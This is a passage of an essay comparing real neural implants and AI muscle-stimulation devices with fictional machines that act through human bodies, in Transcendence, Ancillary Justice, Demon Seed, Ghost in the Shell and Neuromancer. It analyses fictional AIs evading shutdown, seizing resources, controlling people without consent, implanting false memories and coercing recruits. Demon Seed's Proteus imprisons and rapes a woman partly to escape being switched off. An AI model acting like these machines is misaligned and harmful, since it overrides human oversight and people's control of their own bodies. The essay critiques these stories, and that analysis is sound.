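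*Reconnecting body and brain* (Jones, 2026) describes later patients in ReverseParalysis, a European project that finished in 2025. Two people with complete spinal cord injuries, with no voluntary movement or feeling below the injury, regained the ability to stand and walk, and two others recovered some movement in their arms and hands. David Mzee, an earlier patient of the same Swiss researchers, learned to walk with support but says he still depends on a wheelchair.

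In May 2025, surgeons in Beijing gave a man a brain implant and a spinal stimulator in one operation. A year later, doctors had reclassified his injury from complete to incomplete, according to Global Times' *China reports breakthrough in spinal cord injury treatment*. People's Daily's *Brain to regain* (2026) describes him as walking just by imagining the movements. But Global Times also mentions an exoskeleton, a powered frame around the legs, and puts the delay between his intention and the stimulation at "within seconds". Both outlets are Chinese state media, and they are reporting on one patient. A delay of that length might be tolerable in a rehabilitation ward, but with it the paralysed man in *Upgrade* would have lost his fight with Serk.

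Hands are harder than legs in some ways, since they have to do so many different things. Keith Thomas broke his neck diving into a pool in 2020 and can now feed himself, drink from a cup and feel his dog's fur, as Toohey (2026), in *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog*, recounts. His system, which Chad Bouton's team built at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research in New York, stimulates his forearm muscles through the skin. It also sends signals from touch sensors back to his brain. The Brighter Side of News' *Brain implant helps paralyzed man move his hand and feel touch again* gives the details:

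- The software distinguishes three intentions: open the hand, close it, or rest.
- It worked for more than five months without retraining, and was right up to 84.6 per cent of the time.
- Some of Thomas's muscles responded too weakly for everyday tasks, so the team added a 3D-printed brace that bends two of his fingers.
- Separate stimulation of the spinal cord through the skin increased the bending force of his right elbow by 86 per cent, and of his left by 62 per cent, over about 35 weeks.

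Grey regains all his physical abilities at once and becomes more capable than he was before. A chip can send better-timed signals to a muscle, but it can't restore muscle that has wasted during months of paralysis, or nerves that no longer reach it. Thomas's team had to work around those limits with a brace and months of training.

The larger difference is that none of this software has plans of its own. It is designed to infer what the patient wants to do and carry it out, even when it fills in details or, as in Thomas's case, uses AI to steady the grip. In principle, an implant that can make a leg step would respond to a false command as readily as to a real one, so security matters. But an intruder in Thomas's system could do little more than open and close a hand.

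HealthDay's *Mind-Controlled Bionic Suit Lets Paralyzed Patients Feel Every Step* (2026) describes an experiment in which a patient imagined walking to move robotic legs worn by a researcher. The patient already had electrodes in her brain for epilepsy. The system interpreted her intention correctly about 92 per cent of the time. It also stimulated her brain at each step, and she could count the steps with 93 per cent accuracy when the researcher was out of sight. For a few minutes the researcher was something like a host, though a human controlled the legs. The team now has permission to begin trials with paralysed patients.

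### AI that moves a wearer's muscles

With electrical muscle stimulation, software can choose a movement that the wearer hasn't worked out how to make. Electrodes on the skin stimulate the muscles, as in a physiotherapist's stimulator. Researchers have used the technique to teach piano sequences and sign language, but according to the University of Chicago, earlier systems could handle only a narrow set of programmed tasks.

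In *Generative Muscle Stimulation*, Ho, Nith and colleagues (2026) had an AI model produce the instructions as they were needed. One user asks for help putting a bicycle on a bus rack, which is so awkward to use that the local transport agency has built a life-sized practice rack. The system uses the wearer's posture, location and a view of the objects and hands in front of them to work out what to do, then stimulates the muscles. According to New Atlas' *AI suit teaches you new skills by taking control of your muscles*, the equipment includes a suit of electrodes, camera glasses, motion tracking and a model of the same class as GPT-4.1, which can process images and language.

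In 2026 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a smaller device that sounds more like STEM. MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator* describes it as a tool that lets AI "briefly take control of your body". The wearer speaks a request, and Anthropic's model Claude uses the request and a camera's view to choose which finger and wrist muscles to stimulate. The team's own page, Human Operator, promises "Mastery without the years" and shows the device guiding fingers through a simple melody, which is weak evidence of mastery. The device is a working prototype and won a prize at an MIT event.

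In both devices an AI model chooses the movement, which makes them more like STEM in a fight than any brain–spine interface is. But they can make a body do much less than STEM can. Playing a few notes or turning a bicycle rack's handle is much simpler than winning a knife fight, and a muscle that contracts on command still has to work with balance, grip and everything else the wearer is doing. The model also acts on the wearer's request and has no goal of its own that requires the wearer's hand.

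Convenience could still lead people to hand over more control of their bodies. In an earlier project, described by the University of Chicago, Nith and Ho asked whether muscle stimulation could take over part of a physical task, such as cooking, while the person concentrated on something else, such as drafting an essay. Whannell said he had a similar worry about technology. A cook who changed their mind could peel off the electrodes, but Grey's chip was in his spine, and he had to fight it for the use of his hand.

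## Transcendence links healed people to one mind

Will Caster, the uploaded scientist in *Transcendence* (2014), can control many people at once, and he gains access to their bodies by healing them. Many of his hosts come to him voluntarily because they are ill and he can cure them, whereas STEM had to arrange a shooting and an operation to take over one man. Wally Pfister, previously a cinematographer, directed the film from a screenplay by Jack Paglen. It lost money and most critics disliked it, often because of its logic, but it shows with some care how a mind on a computer might get a building constructed.

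### Evelyn, the money and the builders

Will and his wife, Evelyn, are AI researchers. A member of Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT), a group that attacks AI laboratories, shoots Will with a bullet laced with radioactive polonium, leaving him about a month to live. Evelyn steals processors from their laboratory and, with their friend Max Waters, copies Will's mind onto them. Will's body dies, and a program that talks like him asks Evelyn to connect it to the internet. Max doesn't believe it is Will and wants to shut it down, so Evelyn tells him to leave. When RIFT finds her, she connects the program to the internet by satellite and escapes before they destroy the equipment.

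Evelyn had the best chance of stopping the upload while it still ran on a few machines in one building. The New Atlantis attributes her failure to grief, since she believed the program was her husband. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out in a journal review, Baum (2014), *Film Review*, that RIFT made matters worse. Nobody would have uploaded Will if the group's gunman had missed him or killed him at once, and Evelyn wouldn't have rushed to connect him to the internet if its members hadn't burst in.

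Once online, Will makes millions overnight by high-speed trading, and he uses surveillance cameras and the FBI's computers to help catch RIFT members. He has no body to do construction work, so Evelyn goes to Brightwood, a desert town with few jobs, and hires a local construction boss. Over two years, Will and Evelyn build an underground laboratory there, powered by a field of solar panels.

Will gets his laboratory built by paying wages in a town that needs them, which is slower than WOTAN's mind control but much less likely to bring in the army. His builders could quit, but that matters much less once the laboratory has its hundred or so robot workstations. It's a pity that the film skips most of the two years this takes, because that is when Will overcomes most of his difficulty in acting in the physical world.

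### Treatment in return for access

At Brightwood, Will develops nanoparticles, machines too small to see that can rebuild materials, including living tissue. They give a blind man his sight and let people who couldn't walk get up. The Washington Times (2014) compares the site to Lourdes, the French shrine where sick pilgrims seek a cure. Giulio Prisco is a transhumanist, meaning he wants technology to take people beyond their biological limits. His review, *"Transcendence" A Movie Review* (2014), describes how the sick come to be healed and then become part of Will's community.

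The particles stay in the patients' bodies. They can make a patient far stronger, and they connect the patient to Will's network, which lets him speak and act through that person. People changed in this way are known as hybrids. Will tells visiting officials that the hybrids remain autonomous but can also act in unison. By that account, a hybrid is a host only while Will is using the body.

Will doesn't charge his patients, but he gains a lasting connection to their muscles. They probably didn't agree to this. They clearly want him to heal them, but consenting to treatment doesn't normally include letting the healer control your body afterwards, and Will doesn't seem to ask. Even if he had, someone who has been blind for years is in a poor position to bargain. The same particles provide both the cure and the link, so refusing the link would presumably mean refusing the cure.

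Some later hosts know more about what they are getting. RIFT posts a video of a hybrid lifting an 800-pound object, hoping to horrify the public, but according to Baum, it persuades new volunteers to sign up. They have seen what the treatment does to a body, though not necessarily that someone else can control it. Will also learns to revive the dead, who cannot consent. Finally, he sends particles into the sky that fall as rain across the world, so nobody can choose to avoid contact with them.

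Evelyn learns that Will can act through the people he has healed when the construction boss looks into her eyes and tells her, "It's me — I can touch you now." Mind Matters' *Transcendence Review, Part 2* (2022) describes this as Will "possessing" a tradesman. Evelyn begins to have second thoughts at this point. She hired the man for his building skills, but Will now wants to use his hands to touch her and has asked neither of them. Will's hosts have nothing like the input guard that at first made STEM wait for Grey's permission.

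### Benefactor or conqueror

The film's publicity supports the view that Will is a conqueror. The synopsis on Microsoft's page for the film mentions a "seemingly omnipresent quest for power" and warns that there may be no way to stop him. The summary of Time's review, Corliss (2014), *Transcendence Movie Review*, describes him as planning "to transform (or destroy) the world".

Several scenes besides the one with the builder support this view. Will watches Evelyn all day and night, and the screenwriting website Scriptshadow says she starts to feel "like a kept woman". Joseph Tagger, a government scientist and the couple's former mentor, visits Will's facility with an FBI agent, and they conclude that Will is building an army. When RIFT and the FBI later attack, the hybrids fight for him and get up again after being shot. A government would worry about a group like that whatever Will intended.

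Vice's *The Pop Singularity of Transcendence* connects the plot to the "Busy Child", a scenario in James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013). In that scenario, an AI seeking more resources starts to take the physical world apart for materials. Will's pursuit of money, land and particles looks similar, but he mostly uses the particles to repair things.

Those repairs are the main evidence that Will is a benefactor. He cures people, regrows forests and cleans waterways, and at the end gives up his life when Evelyn asks. He tells her he did it all for her, because she had wanted to use science to repair the damage people had done to nature. Michel Maharbiz, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who advised the film-makers, said in an interview for the Sloan Science and Film article *Transcendence* that "in the end the machine wasn't so bad". Locus' *The Colossus of Northern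 California* (2014) compares the film with *The Colossus of New York* (1958), in which a dead scientist's brain controls a huge robot. The scientist, like Will, seems to have become an enemy, but his death suggests that he is still the same man.

Prisco thinks most viewers conclude that the upload was Will and meant well. He also thinks this conclusion was the real reason for many of the bad reviews, because critics would have preferred to see the evil machine lose. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since many critics complained about plot holes, which they could dislike without having any view on mind uploading.

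Baum thinks that whether the characters should have destroyed Will depends on how long the damage lasts, because the virus that kills him also shuts down the internet and perhaps all electronics. If that loss is permanent, Baum thinks they made the wrong decision. Without electronics, people would be stuck on Earth for at most about a billion years, whereas with them they could settle space and last vastly longer. Will was moving in that direction, and judging by his record, he seemed more likely than not to keep doing good. If electronics can recover, Baum thinks they were right to destroy him, because people would gain time to think and would have had a vivid warning before launching another AI.

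The weak part of this argument is Will's record, which covers about two years. For much of that time he still needed Evelyn's cooperation, and a machine that needs people has reasons to treat them well. Baum also credits Will with making the people he treats healthier, stronger and at least as happy, but gives no separate weight to their loss of control over their own bodies. Someone who gives weight to that loss can accept that Will is kind and still want him stopped. Will's death is good evidence that he loved Evelyn, but it doesn't address the builder's loss of control over his body.

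### Cutting the signal and the power

RIFT captures a hybrid and cuts him off from the network, and he dies. Bree, the group's leader, says, "We gave him back his humanity." The New Atlantis calls this one of the film's more profound lines, but adds that many people might give up their humanity to avoid dying. The hybrid might well have been one of them. Losing a link can kill the host, but Will loses little because he has other hosts.

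A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, also separates particles from the network. Isolation killed the captured hybrid, but a cage around the garden at Will and Evelyn's old house kept the virus out, so some particles survived there. Three years after the virus destroyed the rest of the network, Max finds the garden's sunflowers in bloom and sees a drop of water clean a puddle of oil.

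The laboratory also needs electricity, so the FBI and RIFT attack the solar panels. The particles can rebuild broken panels, but the attackers use artillery and destroy much of the power supply.

Their other weapon is a computer virus Max developed with RIFT. Evelyn agrees to infect herself with it and then ask Will to upload her mind, but he realises at once what she is carrying. Then the artillery fatally wounds her, and Bree threatens to kill Max unless Will uploads the virus. Will says he has only enough power to heal Evelyn or upload the virus. Evelyn tells him that Max shouldn't die for what the two of them have done. Will uploads the virus, and it kills him and Evelyn.

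Baum argues that Will is in complete control of the outcome, because the virus works only when he accepts it. Baum is right that nobody could force Will to accept it, but Will's control is not complete, because the artillery leaves him unable to save everyone and he has to choose. Bree's threat works because Will cares what Evelyn wants, and Evelyn cares about Max. It would not have worked on a machine that cared about neither of them.

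The power shortage is hard to believe. Rebuilding a dying woman's body might take a lot of power, but loading a computer virus takes very little. By then Will has also spread to computers all over the world, and most of them don't run on Brightwood's solar panels. The writers needed a limit that would make him choose between his wife and his friend, and they used electricity because it was convenient.

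### Why Will prints his old body

When Evelyn returns to Brightwood with the virus, she finds Will (Johnny Depp) in a living body identical to the one that died. He has had it bioprinted, or built by a machine from living material. He doesn't need it for work, because he has the robot workstations and the hybrids, any one of whom is probably stronger than his new body.

The most likely reason Will printed himself a body is Evelyn. He had already tried to touch her through the builder, and she was horrified, partly because the hands belonged to someone else. A printed body would belong only to him. Max's closing words support this explanation, since he says Will made the garden for the same reason he did everything, "So they could be together."

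A more suspicious viewer could see the body as a means of persuasion. The New Atlantis calls it an "avatar", a figure that the machine presents to people, and Evelyn would find it harder to betray a man with her husband's face than a disembodied voice. Both explanations could be true. But by this time Will hardly needs her practical help, so if he wants to win her over, it is probably because he wants her back.

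Unlike Ultron, Will doesn't need a geneticist to make him a living body, because he has spent two years building the equipment to do it. The virus still kills him in the new body, as it kills the program everywhere else, and he and Evelyn die lying next to each other.

### Russell, Pell and the laws of physics

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, reviewed the film for The Huffington Post in April 2014 under the title *Transcendence: An AI Researcher Enjoys Watching His Own Execution*. He called some technical details "a non-starter" but thought the basic premise of superhuman AI was quite possible. In his view, AI researchers had to take the possibility of success seriously, as nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had before them, and make sure their work didn't endanger people.

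He was more specific in the interviews behind The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines* (2014). He called the upload "the most difficult part to swallow" because the characters attach about 25 electrodes to Will's scalp and drill into his brain a little, while a brain has billions of neurons and trillions of connections. The neuroscientist Christof Koch added that scientists couldn't yet accurately simulate a worm with only 302 nerve cells.

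Both men still took the film's main worry seriously despite these mistakes. Russell told The World that it would be very hard to predict or control machines much smarter than people. He made the same case with the physicist Stephen Hawking and two other scientists in a newspaper article about the film, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (2014). They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

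Russell also said that a machine able to improve itself "can add as much hardware as it wants". At least at first, Will needs a lot to get more hardware, including a fortune from trading, his wife to sign contracts, a building crew and two years. Researchers still disagree about how much faster a real AI could get such things built.

Barney Pell, another AI expert, wrote in a May 2014 article for the technology site Recode that the self-organising particles in the film's 3D printing "could quite possibly violate laws of physics". Maharbiz was less cautious, although he had gone through the script line by line and spent ten hours with Pfister and his team. He said the nanotechnology scenes broke "tons of laws of thermodynamics", citing the power needed to rebuild the solar cells as quickly as the film shows.

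A rough calculation supports him. A factory uses about as much energy to make a solar panel as the panel generates in a year. If the particles used the same amount to rebuild one in ten seconds, they would need about three million times the panel's average power output, and the broken panel could supply none of it. The particles might be far more efficient than a factory, and repairing a panel is easier than making one from sand. Even so, Will would need a very large store of energy, and he keeps losing panels.

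The healing scenes have a similar problem. The New Atlantis argues that particles rebuilding tissue as fast as the film shows would need a source of energy, and the heat they gave off would cook the flesh around them. The magazine also argues that if flesh could repair itself instantly after a massive injury, evolution would probably have given us that ability already. This argument is much weaker, because evolution doesn't produce everything that is possible. Maharbiz mentions that radio communication and turbines never arose in nature.

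Most of these objections concern the particles' speed, so a slower version of Will's treatment might not break any physical law. Patients would then spend weeks in bed while the particles worked, and most of the hybrids who fell in the final battle would stay down. The film ignores how much energy Will needs to heal the sick and revive the dead, then has him run short of it in the last scene.

### A ship that loses all its bodies but one

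In Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013), a machine also acts through many people, but it offers them nothing in return. The Radch, an interstellar empire, conquers planets and keeps some of its prisoners frozen. When a warship needs another body, its medics thaw a prisoner and fit implants that connect the body to the ship's AI and destroy the original person. These bodies are called ancillaries, though people in conquered places call them corpse soldiers.

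The narrator was once *Justice of Toren*, a troop carrier about two thousand years old. One of its units, One Esk, has twenty bodies and says "I" for all of them. It can guard a temple, patrol the streets and wait on its lieutenant at the same time, and it can sing choral music by itself. One Esk's bodies are part of the narrator, whereas Will treats his hybrids as other people he can use, even though they can act together.

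This link can fail too. When an enemy cuts communications in an occupied city, One Esk's bodies lose contact with each other. They have the same memories up to that moment, but none can see what the others see. Anaander Mianaai, the ruler of the Radch, has the same trouble on a much larger scale. She is one person in thousands of bodies spread across her empire, and they have come to disagree so badly that she is secretly at war with herself. Will never faces this problem, perhaps because his network covers one planet and lasts only a couple of years.

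*Justice of Toren* has great physical reach but little freedom, because Mianaai can compel it to obey. She orders One Esk to kill Lieutenant Awn, an officer it loves. It shoots Awn, then turns on Mianaai, and the conflict that follows destroys the ship. One ancillary escapes and later goes by Breq.

Breq can be in only one place, has to turn round to see what is behind her, and can no longer read an officer's feelings from implants as the ship did. She still sings, but with only one voice. She spends almost twenty years on a plan to kill Mianaai, much of it tracking down a gun that can get through Mianaai's armour. She has to deal with the gun's owner face to face, whereas a warship could have sent soldiers. She also picks up Seivarden, a former officer of the ship who is now a drug addict, and gradually comes to rely on her.

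Bree claimed that RIFT had given a dying hybrid his humanity back by cutting him off from Will. Cutting Breq off from the ship doesn't bring back the prisoner whose body she has, because the ship destroyed that person long ago. Breq is a small part of the ship, and she still grieves for Awn.

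## A child as the machine's body in Demon Seed and Ghost in the Shell

Ultron, STEM and Will Caster want bodies for themselves, while the machines in *Demon Seed* (1977) and *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) want offspring. Proteus IV, the computer in *Demon Seed*, holds a woman captive and rapes her to get a child. The program in *Ghost in the Shell*, known as the Puppet Master, tries to persuade a woman to merge her mind with its own.

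### Proteus takes over a house

*Demon Seed* is Donald Cammell's film of a 1973 novel by Dean Koontz. The scientist Alex Harris has built an AI, Proteus, for corporate sponsors who want its help mining the sea floor. Proteus refuses and asks Alex for a terminal so that it can study people. Alex says no and cuts the connection. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Demon Seed*, Proteus's makers accidentally leave one terminal on, in Alex's automated home.

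Alex has moved out, and his wife Susan, a child psychologist, lives alone in the house. It has electronic locks, shutters and cameras, a basement laboratory, and a robot made of a mechanical arm on a motorised wheelchair. Proteus doesn't have to recruit anyone because, as with Tony Stark's robots, the owner has already connected everything.

Proteus locks Susan in, gives her an electric shock when she tries to escape, and performs medical tests on her. It also uses the laboratory to build a stronger machine out of metal triangles. When Alex's colleague Walter Gabler calls at the house, Proteus shows him a synthetic Susan who says she is fine. He comes back, still suspicious, and the new machine kills him. Alex doesn't check on Susan because he thinks the house is "more secure than Fort Knox".

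Proteus then makes sperm from Susan's own cells and rapes her to make her pregnant. She gives in beforehand, but she hasn't consented, because she is a prisoner and Proteus has threatened one of her child patients and used electrodes on her brain. Proteus could have used force from the start, but it needs Susan to love the child because someone will have to raise it.

In *Demon Seed*, Proteus says that people will have to accept it in the form of a child. Its makers are about to switch off the computer, but few people would kill a little girl. The web essay *Demon Seed (1977)* describes the child as combining human mobility with computer intelligence, but mobility is a weaker reason, since a baby is not very mobile and Proteus already has a machine strong enough to kill a man. Proteus also wants a living body for its own sake, and complains that it can't touch Susan as a man could. It has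 no particular fondness for children, and tells Susan that killing 10,000 of them would be worthwhile if this advanced its own evolution.

The pregnancy lasts about a month. Proteus moves the newborn to an incubator, tells Susan and Alex to leave it there for five days, and destroys itself. Susan tries to kill the child, and Alex tries to stop her. The creature that emerges looks like a robot, but its metal shell covers a copy of the couple's dead daughter. The child says "I'm alive" in Proteus's voice.

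### The camera's sympathy for Proteus

Isaacson (2025), in *The tradwife-ghost in the machine*, calls the assault rape and faults the film for presenting it as a marvel. Romantic music plays, Susan looks calm and dreamy, and Proteus shows her a long display of coloured shapes and galaxies. In her book on science fiction cinema, excerpted in Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed (Film)*, Christine Cornea points out that Proteus produces these images to seduce and pacify an unwilling victim.

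Cornea's reading fits the rape scene, where the display could be a kind of sedative, but it doesn't fit the last shot. That shot is a close-up of the child's eye, with the same cosmic imagery in it and music full of wonder. Proteus has destroyed itself by then and nobody in the story is left to pacify, so the wonder must be meant for the audience, and Isaacson's complaint seems right.

Screen Slate's *Demon Seed* is more favorable. It praises Cammell for keeping the story close to Susan's point of view and reads the film as being about how fragile a woman's control over her own body can be. That fairly describes most of the film, but the focus shifts to Alex and the child towards the end. Isaacson connects this shift to the film scholar Vivian Sobchack's argument that science fiction of the period often used a powerful, lovable child to restore a father's weakened authority. Alex has lost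 his wife's affection through his obsession with machines, but he regains a daughter through the child the machine creates.

According to a note by Stephen Bissette on Collecting Koontz, the original Demon Seed novel alternated between Susan's chapters and Proteus's, but only Proteus narrates Koontz's 1997 rewrite.

Bissette describes Proteus as "literally giving birth to itself". Genes don't carry memories, so if the child has Proteus's knowledge, she probably got it in the incubator. Her body is copied from a dead girl's and her mind apparently from Proteus's, so the Puppet Master wouldn't count her as a descendant.

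### A program that someone has shut in a body

Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell*, based on Masamune Shirow's manga, is set in 2029, when many people have cyberbrains, casings that connect the brain to computer networks. A skilled hacker can break into them and alter people's memories. Motoko Kusanagi, who has a human brain in a manufactured body, leads an assault team for Section 9, a government security unit. She is hunting a hacker whom the police call the Puppet Master because of what it does to people.

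One of its victims is a refuse collector who believes that his wife is divorcing him and keeping him from his daughter. A kind stranger in a bar has shown him how to hack into his wife's mind from telephones along his round. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the English dialogue, *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*, the police reveal that he has no wife or daughter, has lived alone for ten years, and has been helping to hack a government interpreter. They can't fully restore his real memories.

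He is a recruited helper rather than a host, but the Puppet Master has given him his reasons as well as his instructions. WOTAN's telephone signal made people obedient, whereas this method leaves a man thinking he is acting for himself, so he will work hard and keep the secret.

The Puppet Master turns out to be Project 2501, a program that Section 6, a rival unit in the Foreign Ministry, uses for espionage and political manipulation. It became aware of itself while moving through networks. Its programmers thought this was a fault and tried to confine it in a physical body, whereas Ultron works hard to get into one. Machines in a factory assemble an artificial woman, who walks out and is hit by a truck, and Section 9 takes in the damaged body.

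When Section 6 comes to collect the damaged body, the Puppet Master speaks through it and demands political asylum as a living being. An official objects that it is only programmed to preserve itself. It replies that the same could be said of DNA, and asks him to prove his own existence. This is a good debating point, but it doesn't show that the Puppet Master is alive. If nobody can say exactly what life is, neither of them can settle the question.

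Section 6 steals the body back. Kusanagi goes after it alone, and a robotic tank nearly destroys her before her partner Batou arrives. She wants to see for herself what is in the Puppet Master's mind, so Batou connects her brain to it.

### Why a copy is not a descendant

The Puppet Master gives Kusanagi its argument for merging in four steps:

1. It is aware of its own existence, but it is incomplete because it lacks two basic processes of living things, reproducing and dying.
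2. Kusanagi objects that it can copy itself. It answers that a copy is "just an identical image", so a single virus might destroy the whole set.
3. Living things avoid this danger through variety. Individuals die, their genes continue in new combinations, and the species doesn't keep the weaknesses of an unchanging system.
4. It therefore wants the two of them to fuse into a new and unique being. Kusanagi will bear their "varied offspring into the net", and it will be able to die.

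Kusanagi already accepts much of this. Early in the film her colleague Togusa, who has a family and an almost entirely human body, asks why she recruited him from the police. She tells him that a team whose members all react the same way is predictable, and adds, "Overspecialize and you breed in weakness."

The claim about viruses is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a new virus can destroy any particular program design. A thousand identical copies share one design, so the chance of losing them all is one in ten. With ten designs whose weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of losing them all falls to one in ten billion.

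The claim about life is weaker, because a mule can't reproduce and is plainly alive. Kusanagi is alive too, and she reminds the Puppet Master that she can't bear children. Reproduction affects whether a species lasts, not whether one of its members is alive. The Puppet Master has also already told Section 9 that it can die because it has a body. It doesn't age, but variety doesn't require ageing, since a parent can go on living beside children who differ from it.

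### Variation without a partner

Software can vary without a body or a partner. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, and copying errors alone produce some variety. Programmers have imitated evolution for decades with genetic algorithms, which generate many versions of a solution, keep the ones that work best, and alter or recombine them. Operating systems also randomize where a program's parts are loaded in memory, so an attack that works on one computer may fail on the next. In the comics, Ultron gets new ideas from its council of other Ultrons. The Puppet Master, which can rewrite human memories, could surely copy itself and alter the copy.

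The figure of one in ten billion depends on the weaknesses being unrelated, which is harder to achieve. Two neural networks trained from different random starting points will differ in almost every internal number, yet an image doctored to fool one will often fool the other. A program that edits itself has a similar problem, because it chooses the edits with the same judgement and blind spots that the edits are meant to correct.

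An outsider could therefore be useful to the Puppet Master. Kusanagi's mind developed in a human brain, so she probably has different weaknesses from a program written for espionage. This is the best argument for a partner, but it doesn't show that the two need to merge, since she could look for the Puppet Master's faults while remaining separate. The Puppet Master doesn't need her body either, as the tank has wrecked most of it and the offspring are to live on the network.

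The Puppet Master also picks its partner for the wrong reason. When Kusanagi asks why it chose her, it says they are alike, "mirror images" of each other's minds. Someone less like it, such as Togusa, would have been a better choice if it wanted variety. The merger also turns two beings into one, which reduces variety until the offspring arrive.

CyberArtsWeb's *More Woman than Woman*, a short essay on female cyborgs, observes that the dialogue idealises sexual reproduction as a way of generating difference. This would explain the gap in the argument. The Puppet Master has good reasons to want variety, but the film presents the merger as a wedding. Its main theme is a wedding song about a god who descends to propose marriage.

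### What Kusanagi agrees to

The Puppet Master treats Kusanagi much better than Proteus treats Susan. Kusanagi connects herself to it by choice, and it asks before merging. She questions it closely and notices that it seems to gain more from the merger than she would. She wants a guarantee that she can still be herself, and it tells her there isn't one. Proteus never gives Susan a chance to refuse, and Will Caster doesn't seem to tell his patients what else his cure will do.

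It isn't clear that Kusanagi agrees to merge with the Puppet Master. In the plot summary on Scraps from the Loft, she accepts, but in the dialogue on the same page she never says yes. Her last question there is why it chose her. It answers with a speech about casting aside their limits, and then Section 6's snipers fire. The filmmakers may have intended her silence as assent, but a decision that will end her as a separate person calls for clearer consent.

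She also has very little freedom to refuse. Her body is in pieces, and helicopters are closing in. Batou has promised to unplug her if she goes in too far, but he loses the sound just as the conversation becomes important. Even in ordinary times she couldn't quit her job and keep her body, because Section 9 owns it and her brain enhancements. And the Puppet Master seems to have been inside her mind already. Earlier in the film, while she is on a boat with Batou, a voice that isn't hers quotes the Bible, much as Will spoke through the builder.

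After the merger she seems content. She tells Batou that she is neither the Major, as her colleagues call her, nor the Puppet Master, and that she now understands the words from the boat. This is weak evidence that Kusanagi consented, since the person who is pleased with the result isn't quite the person who had to decide. Her contentment may also be unreliable, because the refuse collector was sure that he loved a daughter who existed only in his implanted memories.

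According to The Hooded Utilitarian's *Empty Shells*, the manga's Kusanagi is a blank slate, and the program "takes over an empty puppet". That description is harder to apply to the film's Kusanagi, who spends much of the film wondering whether she has a self to lose.

Critics disagree about whether the merger frees her. Silvio's *Refiguring the Radical Cyborg in Mamoru Oshii's Ghost in the Shell* (1999) starts from Donna Haraway's 1985 essay "A Cyborg Manifesto", which treats the cyborg, part machine and part organism, as a possible means of both controlling and liberating women. *Contested Utopias* quotes him as saying that the film gives "an outlet and a voice" to the cyborg's liberating potential while keeping it contained. In *The Gendered Cyborg*'s harsher summary, he concludes that feminist language covers for traditional ideas about men and women. Madeline Ashby is more hopeful. Her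 essay on three Japanese animated works argues that the women in them fundamentally change their bodies, and so overthrow corporate, governmental or paternal control of those bodies and win the right to copy or reproduce them.

The plot supports both views. Kusanagi escapes Section 9, which had a claim on nearly every part of her, but she does so by accepting a proposal that casts her as the mother of someone else's offspring, although she is a soldier who has shown no interest in having any. The two do not fit neatly into the roles of husband and wife, since the Puppet Master speaks with a man's voice from a woman's torso. In Oshii's 2008 revision, its voice is also a woman's.

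### A girl's body at the end

Both films end with a machine's mind in the body of a girl, but for different reasons. In *Demon Seed*, Proteus gives its child the face of the couple's dead daughter, which makes her especially hard for them to kill. In *Ghost in the Shell*, Kusanagi ends up in a child's body by accident. Snipers destroy the Puppet Master's head, Batou loses an arm saving Kusanagi's, and a child-sized body is the only one he can find on the black market. He apologises for it and says it isn't to his taste.

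Proteus's child cannot leave her body and will depend for years on a woman who has just tried to kill her. Kusanagi can replace her body, and the offspring the Puppet Master promised won't need bodies. When Batou invites Kusanagi to stay as long as she likes, she declines, and he offers her the keys to one of his cars.

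## Recruited people in Neuromancer and Person of Interest

The AIs in *Neuromancer* and *Person of Interest* act through recruited helpers rather than hosts. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), Wintermute wants to merge with another mind, as the Puppet Master does. The merger requires a burglary, and Wintermute has no body, so it hires a crew. In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), a surveillance system called the Machine hires an office of typists to maintain its memory.

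### The word Wintermute can't know

Wintermute belongs to the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich family who spend long periods frozen in their villa on a space station. The family planned it as one half of a much more powerful mind, with a second AI, Neuromancer, as the other. Wintermute is compelled to merge with Neuromancer, and compares this compulsion to a salmon's drive to swim upstream. A special police force enforces the law against AIs becoming that powerful.

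To join Wintermute to its other half, a virus has to get through the defences around the family's computers, and somebody has to speak a password to a mechanical head in the villa at the right moment. LitCharts' *Neuromancer*, a study guide, explains that Wintermute doesn't know the password and never can. According to the guide, the spoken step is probably there to restrain Wintermute, which has complete control of cyberspace, the novel's shared virtual world, but much less outside it.

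Lady 3Jane, the only member of the family awake in the villa, knows the word that opens this lock, so Wintermute needs people who can reach her and get her to say it. A robot body could walk up to the head and speak, but it wouldn't know the word.

### Poison, pay and an invented officer

Case, the hacker who will run the virus, once stole from his employers, and they damaged his nervous system so that he could no longer enter cyberspace. A man calling himself Armitage pays for surgery to repair it. Afterwards, according to LitCharts, he tells Case that fifteen sacs of the toxin that crippled him have been placed in the lining of his arteries and are slowly dissolving. If Case finishes the job, Armitage will give him an enzyme to release the sacs and then a change of blood. Otherwise, Case will lose access to cyberspace again.

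The poison is a practical threat because it comes with a deadline and nobody has to follow Case around to enforce it. But when Case sees how strong the family's defences are, he still thinks about backing out. According to LitCharts, his curiosity and love of the work keep him on the job, along with encouragement from Dixie, a dead hacker whose recorded mind the crew has stolen.

Molly, a mercenary, has no sacs in her arteries. When Case asks what Armitage is holding over her, she answers "professional pride". Taciuch quotes this answer in *Neuromancer Part 2*, a set of university notes on the novel, and warns that the truth comes out later. Armitage pays Molly, and she in turn hires a terrorist group, the Panther Moderns, to help steal Dixie from a media company. They tell the authorities that someone has released a chemical in the building that causes homicidal rage, then frighten the staff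 with flashing lights and terrible images. The staff run for the exits, where riot police are expecting a murderous mob. Wintermute has now used several hundred people who have never heard of it.

Molly also pays the Moderns to find out who is behind Armitage, and they come back with the name Wintermute. An employer who recruits people clever enough to rob a guarded building should expect them to investigate the employer too. The discovery does no harm here, because Case and Molly carry on. Wintermute soon contacts Case directly by making a row of payphones ring one after another as he walks past.

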